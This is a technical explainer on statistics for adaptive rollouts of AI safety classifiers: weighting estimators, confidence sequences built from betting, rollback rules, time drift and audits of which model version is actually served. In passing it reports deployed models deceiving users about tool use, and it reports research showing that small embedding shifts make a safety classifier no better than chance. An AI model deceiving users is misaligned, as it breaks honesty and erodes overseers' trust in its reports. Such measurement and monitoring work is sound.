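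Han shows how to keep ordinary Thompson sampling and change the interval instead. In large samples, an arm's average, standardised by its count, has a known non-normal distribution that the analyst can simulate. The distribution depends only on how many arms are tied for best. The analyst doesn't know that number, but two versions are either tied or not, so a cautious analyst could compute the interval for each case and report the wider one.

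### Using the variance of the rollout that happened

The variance-stabilising weights and the batch-by-batch estimates described earlier get round instability by changing the estimator. Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities*, keeps plain AIPW and changes only the assumed variance. The standard error comes from the spread of the AIPW contributions in the actual rollout:

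standard error = (standard deviation of the contributions) / √n

In the running example this would give about 0.079 points after a pass and 0.103 after a failure, which are the correct values. Saco calls the method self-normalised because it estimates the scale from the data.

One of Saco's simulations closely resembles a gated ramp. The first 50 units were split evenly, and the arm that was ahead then received 80% of the rest. The arms had equal means, but the standard deviation of outcomes was three times as large in the new arm as in the other. An interval with one fixed variance had 99–100% coverage when the noisier arm received 80% of the units and 89% when it received 20%. The self-normalised interval had 94–97% coverage in both cases.

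The method requires that units not affect one another and that they come from an unchanging population, or at least one with a constant average effect. Every unit in the estimate needs a logged probability above a fixed minimum for each arm, and the predictions may use only past data. The developer must also set the end of the experiment in advance. In another simulation, with 500 units and an adaptive rule, coverage was 94% with the logged probabilities but 6% when the analyst assumed a probability of 50% throughout. Saco suggests checking the log by grouping units with similar logged probabilities and comparing those probabilities with the share of each group that received the new version.

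According to Saco's theorem, the estimate has a normal limit under these conditions even if its data also determine the allocation. This result is too general, as the running example shows. If the classifiers are equal and the estimate covers both periods, the estimated difference divided by its standard error averages about −0.73 after a pass and +0.56 after a failure. Its overall mean is −0.08 instead of zero, and larger periods don't change this. By symmetry, the 95% interval still has 95% coverage here, but after a pass nearly all its errors favour the new classifier, so the chance of wrongly declaring it better is 5% instead of 2.5%.

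Leaving the first period out of the estimate solves this problem, because the gate's outcome is then fixed before the data in the estimate arrive. Saco's simulation likewise left out its first 50 units. After a pass, leaving out the first period lowers the standard error of the IPW estimate from 0.079 to 0.063 points, because IPW gives that noisy period so much weight. After a failure, the standard error rises from 0.103 to 0.145 points.

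### Simulating the allocation rule

If the estimate is not normally distributed, the analyst can work out its actual distribution. *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (Niu and Ren, 2026) does this for experiments in which a pilot sets the assignment probabilities for a follow-up stage. It assumes that units are independent and come from one population, and that each stage makes up a fixed share of the experiment. In large samples, the weighted estimates then behave like a sum of normal variables with random weights, because the pilot's error also determines how much noise the follow-up adds.

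This makes the distribution easy to simulate, and the time the simulation takes doesn't depend on the number of conversations. For the running example, the analyst draws a first-period error, applies the gate to it, draws a second-period error with the resulting precision, and averages the two. If the classifiers are equal, 95% of these averages lie within 0.18 points of zero. But a single cut-off of 0.18 points is again too wide after a pass and too narrow after a failure, so it is better to divide each simulated average by its own standard error before finding the cut-off.

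Niu and Ren compared the power of nine tests, partly on data modelled on a blood pressure trial, and no test was best in every case. The batch-by-batch test could be more powerful for discrete outcomes, and their weighted tests were more powerful for continuous ones. A harm rate is based on yes/no outcomes, which are discrete, so the simpler batch-by-batch test seems a reasonable default for a safety classifier.

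*Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) simulates the whole experiment instead of its large-sample limit. To test whether an arm's mean is 0.5, for example, the analyst reruns the allocation rule many times on simulated outcomes with that mean, and rejects 0.5 if the observed average is unusual among the simulated averages. The analyst repeats the test for other values, and those not rejected form the confidence interval.

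The simulation also has to assume a mean for the other arm, and this can cause false positives. One of the paper's examples, "explore-then-commit", splits traffic evenly for half of the experiment and then sends everything to the leader, much like a gated ramp that ends in full release or full rollback. If the arms are nearly equal, a small error in the other arm's assumed mean changes how often each arm wins, and this error doesn't shrink fast enough to become harmless. Using the observed mean raised the false-positive rate by up to 12 percentage points. The paper's solution is to add a small bonus to the other arm's mean, so that the simulated rule sends fewer units to the arm under test and the simulation allows for more chance variation. With the bonus, the error rate matched the intended level.

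In tests with three arms and up to 1,600 units, the intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of the next best method. The largest gains were for the worst arm, which had the least data. In a reanalysis of a real experiment on the wording of ballot measures, with 1,000 observations, intervals for the three least popular proposals narrowed by up to about half, while those for the best-performing proposals became slightly wider. Simulation also works for explore-then-commit, where weighting methods fail because the losing arm gets no traffic in the second half.

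A developer could not apply these results directly to the running example. The proof covers only two-arm explore-then-commit, one UCB rule and one type of rule that keeps a minimum amount of random assignment. The intervals are also for one arm's mean, not the difference between two arms' means. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses simulation to build intervals for the average reward of an allocation policy and for contrasts between policies.

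Simulation can also require a lot of computation at the planning stage. According to *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a power analysis has to recalibrate the test for every simulated experiment. With 1,000 calibration runs for each of 1,000 experiments, that takes a million simulations.

### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test, like the one for the ECMO trial, also reruns the allocation rule, but it keeps the observed outcomes fixed. For the running example, the analyst would redraw the first-period assignments at 5%, apply the gate to the new totals, redraw the second-period assignments at the resulting share, and compare the new difference between the arms with the observed difference. The test is valid at any sample size and doesn't need a stable design. It remains valid if a jailbreak appears halfway through,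 because each outcome stays at the time it was observed.

The choice of statistic affects the power of the test. In the counts used earlier, the new classifier's harm rate was 0.20 points lower. About 3% of reruns would produce an IPW difference at least that large in either direction, and in many of those the gate fails and the estimate is noisier. If the analyst divides each difference by its own standard error, fewer than 1% of reruns are as extreme as the real result.

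The randomisation test checks only whether the new classifier made no difference to any conversation. An analyst usually gets a confidence interval by repeating the test for other constant effects, but a yes/no outcome can't change by 0.2 percentage points in every conversation. The test is therefore better for deciding whether a difference is real than for measuring a change in a harm rate. Like simulation, it also needs a rule that the analyst can rerun, and no such rule exists if a manager decided on the expansion after looking at a dashboard.

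### Which rollouts have a stable average

The average-allocation estimator requires only that each arm's average allocation probability settle at a value above a fixed minimum. The individual probabilities and their inverses don't have to settle. Strong stability guarantees that the average settles this way, but weak stability doesn't.

A ramp that responds to a warning by slowing down can meet the average-allocation condition without being weakly stable. Suppose a developer plans three equal periods and starts the new classifier at 5%. After a good first period, its share is 50% in both of the others. After a bad one, its share is 20% and then 80%. The average allocation is 35% in both cases, but the average inverse probability is 8 in one and 8.75 in the other. The table compares this ramp with other rollouts as their periods or total traffic grow:

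| Rollout | Average allocation to the new version | Average inverse probability |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled ramp from 5% to 50% | Settles at 27.5% | Settles at 11 |
| Gated ramp, new version better | Settles at 27.5% | Settles at 11 |
| Gated ramp, versions equal | Ends at 27.5% or 5% | Ends at 11 or 20 |
| Ramp that slows after a warning, versions equal | Settles at 35% | Ends at 8 or 8.75 |
| Thompson sampling, versions equal | Stays random | Stays random |
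| Thompson sampling, new version worse | Falls towards zero | Grows without limit |
| UCB, versions equal | Settles at 50% | Undefined |

Slowing down is suitable only if the developer is willing to expand after a bad first period. For a safety classifier, a bad result may be a reason to stop, and then the average again depends on chance whenever the classifiers are equal. A traffic floor keeps the average away from zero but doesn't remove this dependence. With a floor of 10%, Thompson sampling can still end anywhere between 10% and 90% if the classifiers are equal.

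An unstable average removes the guarantee, but the resulting error may be small. In the running example, which has only one decision point, 95% intervals still had 94–95% coverage in the cases worked out earlier. Coverage could be much lower for a bandit with hundreds of updates. Before launch, a developer can check whether the average settles by simulating the planned rule with two identical arms and plotting the average allocation from each run. If the spread of these averages shrinks as the simulated experiment gets longer, the average is settling. For the gated ramp, the plot would show two spikes, at 5% and 27.5%, however long the experiment ran.

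## Deciding to expand or roll back while data arrive

Developers who watch a rollout can respond to the results by changing how much traffic each version gets, or by ending the comparison and either rolling the new version back or releasing it to everyone. The weighting and averaging methods described so far deal with changes in traffic, and mostly assume that the developer decides beforehand when the experiment will end. Deciding when to stop based on the results causes a separate problem, even in an A/B test that splits traffic evenly throughout.

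### Repeated looks at a fixed test

If an analyst applies a 5% significance test once, it gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical versions. Each additional look, meaning another test as data arrive, raises that rate. If the analyst stops at the first significant result and the looks are equally spaced, the false-alarm rate is 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Klim McPherson explained this problem to doctors in 1974, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*. McPherson's remedy was to use a stricter threshold at each look. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall rate at 5%.

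This remedy can also work under adaptive allocation. Suppose a rollout has ten batches and the analyst updates the batch-by-batch test statistic after each one. If the versions are equal, the statistic behaves as it would in a fixed experiment with ten equally spaced looks, so McPherson's threshold applies.

Software can test accumulating data far more often than a clinical trial committee can. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports 100 simulated comparisons of identical versions, tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard 5% tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms. With no limit on the number of tests, the false alarm rate would approach 100%, because the standardised difference between identical arms keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

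### Betting on the next harmful conversation

A confidence sequence provides an interval at every moment, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value, so experimenters can check the results at any time and as often as they like. One way to build it is to bet against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose the new and old safety classifiers are equally good, and each conversation goes to the new one with probability g. Each harmful conversation then comes from the new arm with probability g. A gambler who suspects that the new classifier is worse starts with a capital of 1 and guesses a higher probability, q. Each harmful conversation changes the capital K as follows:

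K → K × q/g if the new classifier let the harm through

K → K × (1 − q)/(1 − g) if the old one did

If the classifiers are equal, the expected multiplier is g × q/g + (1 − g) × (1 − q)/(1 − g) = 1. The capital is then a martingale, which statisticians call a test martingale when they use it as evidence. The gambler can change q and the developer can change g after every bet, as long as they set both before the next outcome. The bet therefore remains valid when a gated ramp or a bandit changes g.

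With g = 0.5, q = 0.6 is the right guess if the new classifier lets through 1.5 times as much harm as the old one. Each harmful conversation in the new arm then multiplies the capital by 1.2, and each one in the old arm multiplies it by 0.8. If the first comes from the new arm and the second from the old, the capital goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 0.96. If 60 of the first 100 come from the new arm, the capital is 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5. If 120 of the first 200 do, it is about 56.

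Ville's inequality limits how often this happens by luck. If the capital starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. The average final capital is then at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. Since that average can't exceed 1, the probability is at most 5%. A developer who rolls back when the capital reaches 20 will therefore wrongly roll back an equally good classifier in at most 5% of rollouts, even if they check after every conversation.

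To get an interval, the gambler also bets against other hypotheses. If the new classifier's harm rate is r times the old one's, a harmful conversation comes from the new arm with probability rg/(rg + 1 − g), which replaces g in the odds. The confidence sequence contains every r against which the capital is still below 20. It excludes the true r only if the capital from betting against that r reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of this to 5%.

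The gambler can test for a difference in either direction by spreading the initial capital evenly over all guesses q between 0 and 1. After 100 harmful conversations, 60 of them in the new arm, the resulting interval for r runs from about 0.8 to 2.9. An ordinary 95% interval, calculated for a single planned look at that point, would run from just above 1.0 to 2.3. Because the wider interval includes 1, a developer who monitors continuously cannot yet conclude that the new classifier is worse, although one who planned only this look could.

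### Monitoring a bandit

The bet above uses only harmful conversations. For other outcomes, an analyst can build a confidence sequence around the IPW estimate, but a bandit may reduce an arm's probability so quickly that the weights become unusable. Liang and Bojinov (2024), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, solve this with the Mixture Adaptive Design, which combines any bandit with a fair coin. If the bandit would give the new version to unit t with probability b_t, the design uses

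g_t = δ_t/2 + (1 − δ_t) × b_t

The developer chooses in advance the sequence δ_t, the share of units that the coin assigns. It may shrink towards zero, but more slowly than 1/t^(1/4), so that the estimated variance stays reliable. Each unit's variance estimate divides a squared outcome by a squared probability, so the square of that estimate can be of order 1/δ_t⁴. Errors in these estimates average out if 1/δ_t⁴ grows more slowly than t.

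For developers who care most about users in the experiment, Liang and Bojinov suggest δ_t = 1/t^0.24. The coin then assigns about 33% of traffic at unit 100, 11% at unit 10,000 and 3.6% at unit one million. Suppose the better version succeeds with 80% of users, the other succeeds with 60%, and the bandit always picks the better one by unit 10,000. At that point, including the coin results in about one fewer success per 100 users than using the bandit alone. A developer who wants an answer quickly can instead keep δ_t constant. One who expects a small effect can start with the coin and shift traffic to the bandit later, when there are enough data to guide it.

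The interval extends on either side of the IPW estimate by

(1/t) × √[2(S + 1/η²) × ln(√(Sη² + 1)/α)]

Here S is the sum of the estimated variances of the t contributions, so √S/t is roughly the standard error. The constant η determines when the interval is narrowest relative to that standard error. With α = 0.05, its half-width depends on how the data so far compare with the sample for which the developer tuned η:

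| Data so far, as a share of the tuned sample | Half-width in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 |
| 10% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 3.0 |
| 400% | 3.1 |

An ordinary 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96 standard errors throughout. Even at its best, the confidence sequence needs about 2.4 times as much data to be equally narrow. Tuning it for an early date widens it only slightly later on. If the developer tunes it for a tenth of the planned sample, the half-width at the end is about 3.2 standard errors.

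Liang and Bojinov calculate η from the planned number of units, which works well when each unit adds a variance of around one. With an even split and a harm rate of 1%, each conversation adds only about 0.04, and this calculation gives a half-width of 5.1 standard errors at the planned end of the experiment. A developer monitoring a rare harm should therefore calculate η from the expected value of S instead.

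The guarantee holds only in large samples, so Liang and Bojinov also ran simulations with Thompson sampling, using 10,000 units and 100 repetitions. The mixed design had the intended coverage and detected a large effect almost as soon as fair randomisation did. Thompson sampling alone had too little coverage when the arms differed, and in many runs it never detected the difference. Fair randomisation usually stopped sooner, but the mixed design generally produced better outcomes for users overall.

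These coverage results are weaker evidence than they seem. Liang and Bojinov measured the share of time points at which the interval contained the true effect. The requirement for a confidence sequence is stricter, because in 95% of runs the interval should contain the true effect at every time point.

In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, Molitor and Gold (2026) narrow the intervals by replacing the IPW contributions with AIPW ones, which use each unit's characteristics to predict its outcome. In simulations with 10,000 units, this made the intervals 40–70% narrower on average when the characteristics were moderately or strongly predictive, although the abstract gives the maximum as 60%. With many irrelevant characteristics and fewer than about 1,000 units, the adjustment could widen the intervals.

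Molitor and Gold also simulated an adaptive experiment by resampling data from a fully randomised trial of ways to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, which had about 32,000 participants. The simulation included 13 of the roughly 25 interventions, and the adjustment improved precision by up to 60–75%. Some of this gain probably had little to do with participants' characteristics. The outcome was a score from 1 to 100, and plain IPW weights the whole score, so even predicting the average score for everyone would have improved precision. For a harm rate of 1%, the gain from predicting the average would be tiny, as the earlier AIPW calculations showed.

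The other extension sends more traffic to arms that get little under a bandit. Once an arm's interval excludes zero, the design reduces that arm's weight and redistributes the freed traffic. Suppose a bandit gives three candidate prompts 80%, 15% and 5% of traffic, and only the first has a clear effect. If its weight falls to one half, the shares become 48%, 31% and 21%. In simulations with four treatments, the design was much better at detecting the effects of the two weakest with this extension. It also assigned more units to inferior arms, which may be acceptable for prompts that differ in style but is hard to justify for a classifier that lets more harm through.

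### When a fixed-time interval is enough

If the developer sets the end of the experiment in advance, an always-valid interval is unnecessarily wide. Bibaut and Kallus describe variance-stabilising weights as the solution in that case, even if the allocation adapts throughout. Molitor and Gold likewise say that researchers with a preset sample size may prefer a fixed-time interval. If the developer may stop the experiment because of the results, the interval has to account for that.

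Bibaut and Kallus point out that adaptive allocation and adaptive stopping are essentially the same problem for estimating the mean of a single arm. The outcomes on the new classifier arrive one after another, and both the bandit and the stopping rule affect only how many of them the analyst sees. A confidence sequence indexed by that number is valid under both if the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. The analyst can compare two arms with 95% confidence by combining two such sequences at 97.5% each.

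Always-valid intervals are built to hold under the worst stopping rule, so they are usually wider than necessary for the rule the developer actually uses. The exception is stopping when the confidence sequence first excludes zero. According to Bibaut and Kallus, this rule is the worst case, so a well-calibrated sequence isn't wider than necessary for it, and the developer doesn't need a second analysis of the same hypothesis.

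Many rollouts fall between these cases because the developer looks once a day for a few weeks. A group sequential test suits this schedule. It divides the permitted 5% of false alarms among the looks, but the analyst has to estimate the final sample size in advance. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares the options in simulations with 500 users per arm, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and one-sided 5% tests. The Bonferroni method simply divides the 5% by the number of looks. Power was as follows:

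| Test | 14 looks | 56 looks | A look after every observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, correct sample size | 90–93% | 89–93% | Not practical |
| Group sequential, expected size 50% too high | 72–83% | 71–82% | Not practical |
| Always-valid | 67–72% | 69–75% | 71–77% |
| Bonferroni | 75% | 62% | 40% |

A single test at the end would have had about 94% power, so planned looks lose almost no power if the planned sample size is right. The group sequential test's false-alarm rate rose to 7–8% when the experiment ran past its planned size. Always-valid tests are better when traffic is unpredictable or when waiting a day for the next look would be dangerous.

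### Canary tests at Netflix and Uber

In a canary test, a company gives a new software release to a small random group of users and watches for faults before releasing it more widely. Netflix uses A/B tests in its deployment process for this purpose. According to Lindon and colleagues, who work there, developers used to apply fixed-sample tests repeatedly to spot faults early, which produced false alarms and led people to search for bugs that didn't exist.

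Their sequential test compares whole distributions instead of averages. One of Netflix's metrics is the delay between pressing play and seeing the video. A release could leave the average delay unchanged but make very long delays more common, which Netflix's engineers would consider a severe fault. The test draws a confidence band around each arm's distribution that holds at all times. It reports a fault once the bands show that delays in the new arm have shifted upwards somewhere. It passes the release once the bands show that any upward shift is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose, because a test of a good release might otherwise never end.

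In one real canary test, this method detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the method detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) found, for a streaming canary test, that predicting outcomes from other data can speed up detection further. Safety tests of AI models are unlikely to be this fast, because harmful replies are much rarer than video starts.

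Uber's *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* combines sequential tests with a ramp. In its example, the new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users. Until the last stage, the control group is the same size as the treatment group, and the analysis ignores everyone else. The split among analysed users therefore stays at 50%, which removes adaptive allocation and leaves only adaptive stopping. However, most of the data on the old version goes unused. In the first period of the running example, comparing 5% of traffic with another 5% instead of the remaining 95% would raise the standard error by about 38%.

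The Uber paper also warns that several observations from one user are not independent. When it tested methods on real data, checking results hourly for a week, a sequential test that did not account for this gave too many false alarms, while three corrected versions kept the false alarm rate below 5%. The bet on harmful conversations has the same weakness if the developer randomises users, because one persistent user could produce a long run of harmful conversations in the same arm. Counting only each user's first harmful conversation would fix this.

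### A rollback rule for the safety classifier

The developer in the running example could replace the single check between periods with two bets that run continuously. The first is against the hypothesis that the new classifier is no worse than the old one, and triggers a rollback if it succeeds. The second is against the hypothesis that the new classifier lets through at least 20% more harm, and permits full release if it succeeds.

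The two bets need different thresholds because a false release, which exposes every user to a worse classifier, does more harm than a false rollback, which delays an improvement. The developer might therefore roll back when the first bet reaches 10, which limits the chance of a false rollback to 10%, and release only when the second reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false release to 1%.

Suppose the old classifier lets harm through in 1% of conversations and the new one in 1.5%, and the gambler has guessed this ratio correctly. The average time to a rollback is then approximately:

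| Rollback threshold | Conversations, 5% on the new classifier | Extra harmful replies | Conversations, 50% on the new classifier | Extra harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45,000 | 11 | 9,100 | 23 |
| 20 | 59,000 | 15 | 12,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 23 | 18,000 | 46 |

A small share makes detection about five times slower but halves the harm done in the meantime. The threshold has a modest effect because the delay grows with its logarithm. The guess about how much more harm the new classifier lets through matters more. If the true increase is only 20% and the split is even, a gambler who bets on 50% tends to lose capital in the long run, and the rollback may never happen. Spreading the capital over several guesses avoids this but makes the delay somewhat longer when the fault is large.

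Proving safety takes longer than detecting a serious fault. If the classifiers are equally good, the second bet's capital takes about 110,000 conversations to reach 100 at an even split, and about 550,000 if the new classifier gets 5% of traffic. Waiting for that much evidence before the first expansion would be impractical. The developer could raise the new classifier's share in steps on weaker evidence, keep both bets running, and reserve the threshold of 100 for full release. Each bet's capital carries over between steps because the odds always use the current g.

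An automatic rollback also distorts the final estimate, since it happens only when the new version looks bad. With an even split, a guess of q = 0.6 and a threshold of 20, the time of the rollback almost completely determines the measured ratio of harm rates:

| Harmful conversations before rollback | Of these, in the new arm | Measured ratio of harm rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 2.3 |
| 150 | 90 | 1.5 |
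| 500 | 283 | 1.3 |

If the true ratio is 1.5, nearly two-thirds of rollbacks happen before the 150th harmful conversation, and the estimated ratio in those rollbacks is too high. Even if the classifiers are identical, the estimated ratio is above 1.2 in every rollback under this rule. Estimates at release tend to be too low, because the rule selects classifiers that have looked good so far.

The confidence sequence remains valid at the moment of rollback, so the developer should report its interval and treat the point estimate as probably too high. Lindon and colleagues note that continuing the test would make the estimate more precise without invalidating the interval. This may be reasonable when the problem is a slow-loading video, but when a classifier is letting harm through, continuing would expose more users to that harm. If the developer rolls back instead, the estimate covers only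 the traffic before the rollback, which may be a single morning.

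## Change over time and spillover between arms

Live traffic changes while a rollout runs, and the version one user gets can affect what happens to another. Either problem can make identical versions look different or hide a real difference, and more traffic doesn't solve it.

### Two identical classifiers and a new jailbreak

Suppose the two classifiers in the running example are equally good, and the new one's share rises from 5% to 50% between the periods. A jailbreak spreads in the meantime, so both classifiers let harm through in 1% of conversations in the first period and 3% in the second. If every count equals its expected value, the data are:

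| | New classifier | Old classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 950 of 95,000 (1%) |
| Second period | 1,500 of 50,000 (3%) | 1,500 of 50,000 (3%) |
| Both periods | 1,550 of 55,000 (2.82%) | 2,450 of 145,000 (1.69%) |

The classifiers do equally well in each period, yet the new one's overall harm rate is 1.13 percentage points higher, a gap of about 14 standard errors. Time confounds the comparison because the new classifier screened 91% of its conversations in the dangerous period, compared with 34% for the old one. A ramp on a fixed schedule would give the same result.

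The error is 56% of the change in the harm rate, so even a much smaller change can mislead. A rise from 1% to 1.2% would make the new classifier look 0.11 percentage points worse, which is about two standard errors. That would hide more than half of a true improvement of 0.2 points. If the harm rate fell instead, the new classifier would look better than it is.

Weights based on the average allocation reproduce the error. The new classifier's average allocation is 27.5%, so its estimated harm rate is

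(50 + 1,500) / 0.275 / 200,000 = 2.82%

and the same calculation gives 1.69% for the old one. Every harmful conversation in an arm gets the same weight, whichever period it comes from. Weights based on each period's own probability remove the error:

New: (50/0.05 + 1,500/0.5) / 200,000 = 2%

Old: (950/0.95 + 1,500/0.5) / 200,000 = 2%

The average-allocation estimator fails here because its assumption of stable outcomes doesn't hold. Zhang and van der Laan say their framework can handle factors that affect the allocation but don't affect the outcome once the arm and the other characteristics are given. The period is such a factor only if outcomes, given the arm and those characteristics, don't drift.

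An analyst can correct the estimator by treating the period as one of the conversation's characteristics. The average allocation is then 5% for first-period conversations and 50% for second-period ones, and the estimated effect is zero. If nothing has drifted, this adjustment raises the standard error from 0.050 to 0.079 points. An analyst who assumes a constant effect can lower the standard error to 0.058 points by giving more weight to the period with the more precise estimate.

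The repair also requires positivity in every period, so it would not work in the earlier rollout from 50% to 100%. A developer who relies on the relaxed positivity condition loses this protection against drift.

When a bandit changes its probabilities every few minutes, averaging within each day reduces the variance, but changes during the day can still bias the estimate. Shorter periods reduce this risk but leave fewer units in each arm per period.

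The bets on harmful conversations described earlier remain valid under drift that affects both arms equally, because their odds don't depend on the overall harm rate.

The effect can change over time whatever weighting scheme the developer uses. If the new classifier halves every kind of harm, its effect is −0.5 points in the first period and −1.5 in the second. The average of −1.0 differs from both, so the developer should report each period's effect along with the average.

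### How much AI traffic changes

OpenAI's data suggest that large changes are common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed content and deceiving the user about tool use. The median variation within a deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these deployments, so shifts in use can't explain all of the variation.

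Another calculation by Williams and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the mix of conversations. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and in conversations from its own, using the same simulated environment. The misbehaviour rates differed by a factor of up to about 2.5. The older conversations also contained replies by GPT-5.2, so changes in how people used the models may not explain the whole difference. The researchers list several reasons why use changes, including new applications, third-party tools, world events and the seasons.

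Users also learn, and this kind of drift can differ between arms. Suppose the old model's answers help in 60% of conversations, while the new model's answers help in 57% during a user's first week with it and 63% after that. A one-week test would show a loss of 3 points, and a four-week test would show a gain of 1.5 points. Each step of a ramp adds users who are new to the model, which delays the improvement in the new arm's average. Comparing users by how long they have had the new model would reveal this pattern, but weighting by period alone would not.

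Learning can be slow even when the developer encourages it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, it added start-up notices and a selector to show users that they could raise the setting again, but most kept the default.

That change was one of three that together looked to users like a general decline in quality:

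| Change to Claude Code | In effect in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

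The prompt line was released alongside Opus 4.7. Anthropic later found that the line lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in one evaluation. Comparing Opus 4.7 after its launch with Opus 4.6 before it would have attributed this drop to the new model. If the "before" data came from March, the lower effort setting would have biased the comparison in favour of Opus 4.7. A simultaneous randomised comparison under the same prompt would have had the line in both arms. Two unrelated experiments, one on message queuing and one on the display of reasoning, also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. Developers who run several experiments at once should therefore log every assignment, not only the one they are analysing.

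A model update can affect how well a safety classifier works even if the classifier itself stays the same. Some classifiers read embeddings, the numerical representations that a model computes from text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted such embeddings by about one degree. The classifier's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it separates harmful from harmless text, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so monitoring confidence would give little warning. These shifts were artificial, and a real update could do more or less damage.

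If only the new classifier in a rollout reads embeddings, such an update would affect just the new arm. Weighting by period would then correctly show that the new arm had become worse, but the cause would be the combination of the classifier and the updated model. The developer should start a new experiment after an update like this.

### Which version users actually get

Customers who compare models through an API, the interface for calling a model from other software, may not know when a model changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even if nothing changes, so the method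 compares their averages over adjacent 24-hour windows and flags only unusually large shifts.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19. The average across all endpoints was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-week comparison of two endpoints would have about a one-in-eight chance of including a change, though rates varied widely between providers. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed the nature of a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes monitoring with e-values, which can be checked continuously because they accumulate evidence like the gambler's capital in the bets described earlier.

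System prompts can also change without the developer's approval. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X got a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users get. It reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 met the full criterion, which requires a versioned record of what the developer evaluated, an identifier of the served version that API users can see, and a clear account of which changes lead to re-evaluation.

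Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reached a similar result with a different sample of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers published quantitative safety results, but none let an outsider trace an API response back to the evaluation of the version that produced it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the underlying model over ten documented releases. None of the seven developers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

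Both audits cover public documentation, so they don't show that developers lose track of their own versions. Abraham and Bucknall also found a working solution at the hosting company Replicate, which identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether the deployment has changed.

A deployed version includes more than the model's weights. The LessWrong post *The name is not the model* argues that safety depends on the whole served system, including the system prompt, filter version, sampling settings and serving path. It compared two routes to a model under the same name. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt, while none did on the other. A developer running a rollout should therefore log all these components for every request. It should also log which model answered, since a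 fallback like Fable's to Opus can change the model partway through a conversation.

### Misrouted requests at Anthropic

From 5 August 2025, a bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routine change to load balancing on 29 August sent many more requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, it peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September.

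The problem looks larger when measured by users than by requests. Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) said it affected a small percentage of requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Because routing was "sticky", follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the errors clustered in particular conversations.

Similar errors could distort an experiment, although these requests were not part of a published one. If 16% of the conversations assigned to a new classifier went to the old one instead, a true fall of 0.20 points in the harm rate would look like a fall of 0.17. Comparing conversations by the arm they were assigned to keeps the benefit of randomisation, although it underestimates the classifier's effect.

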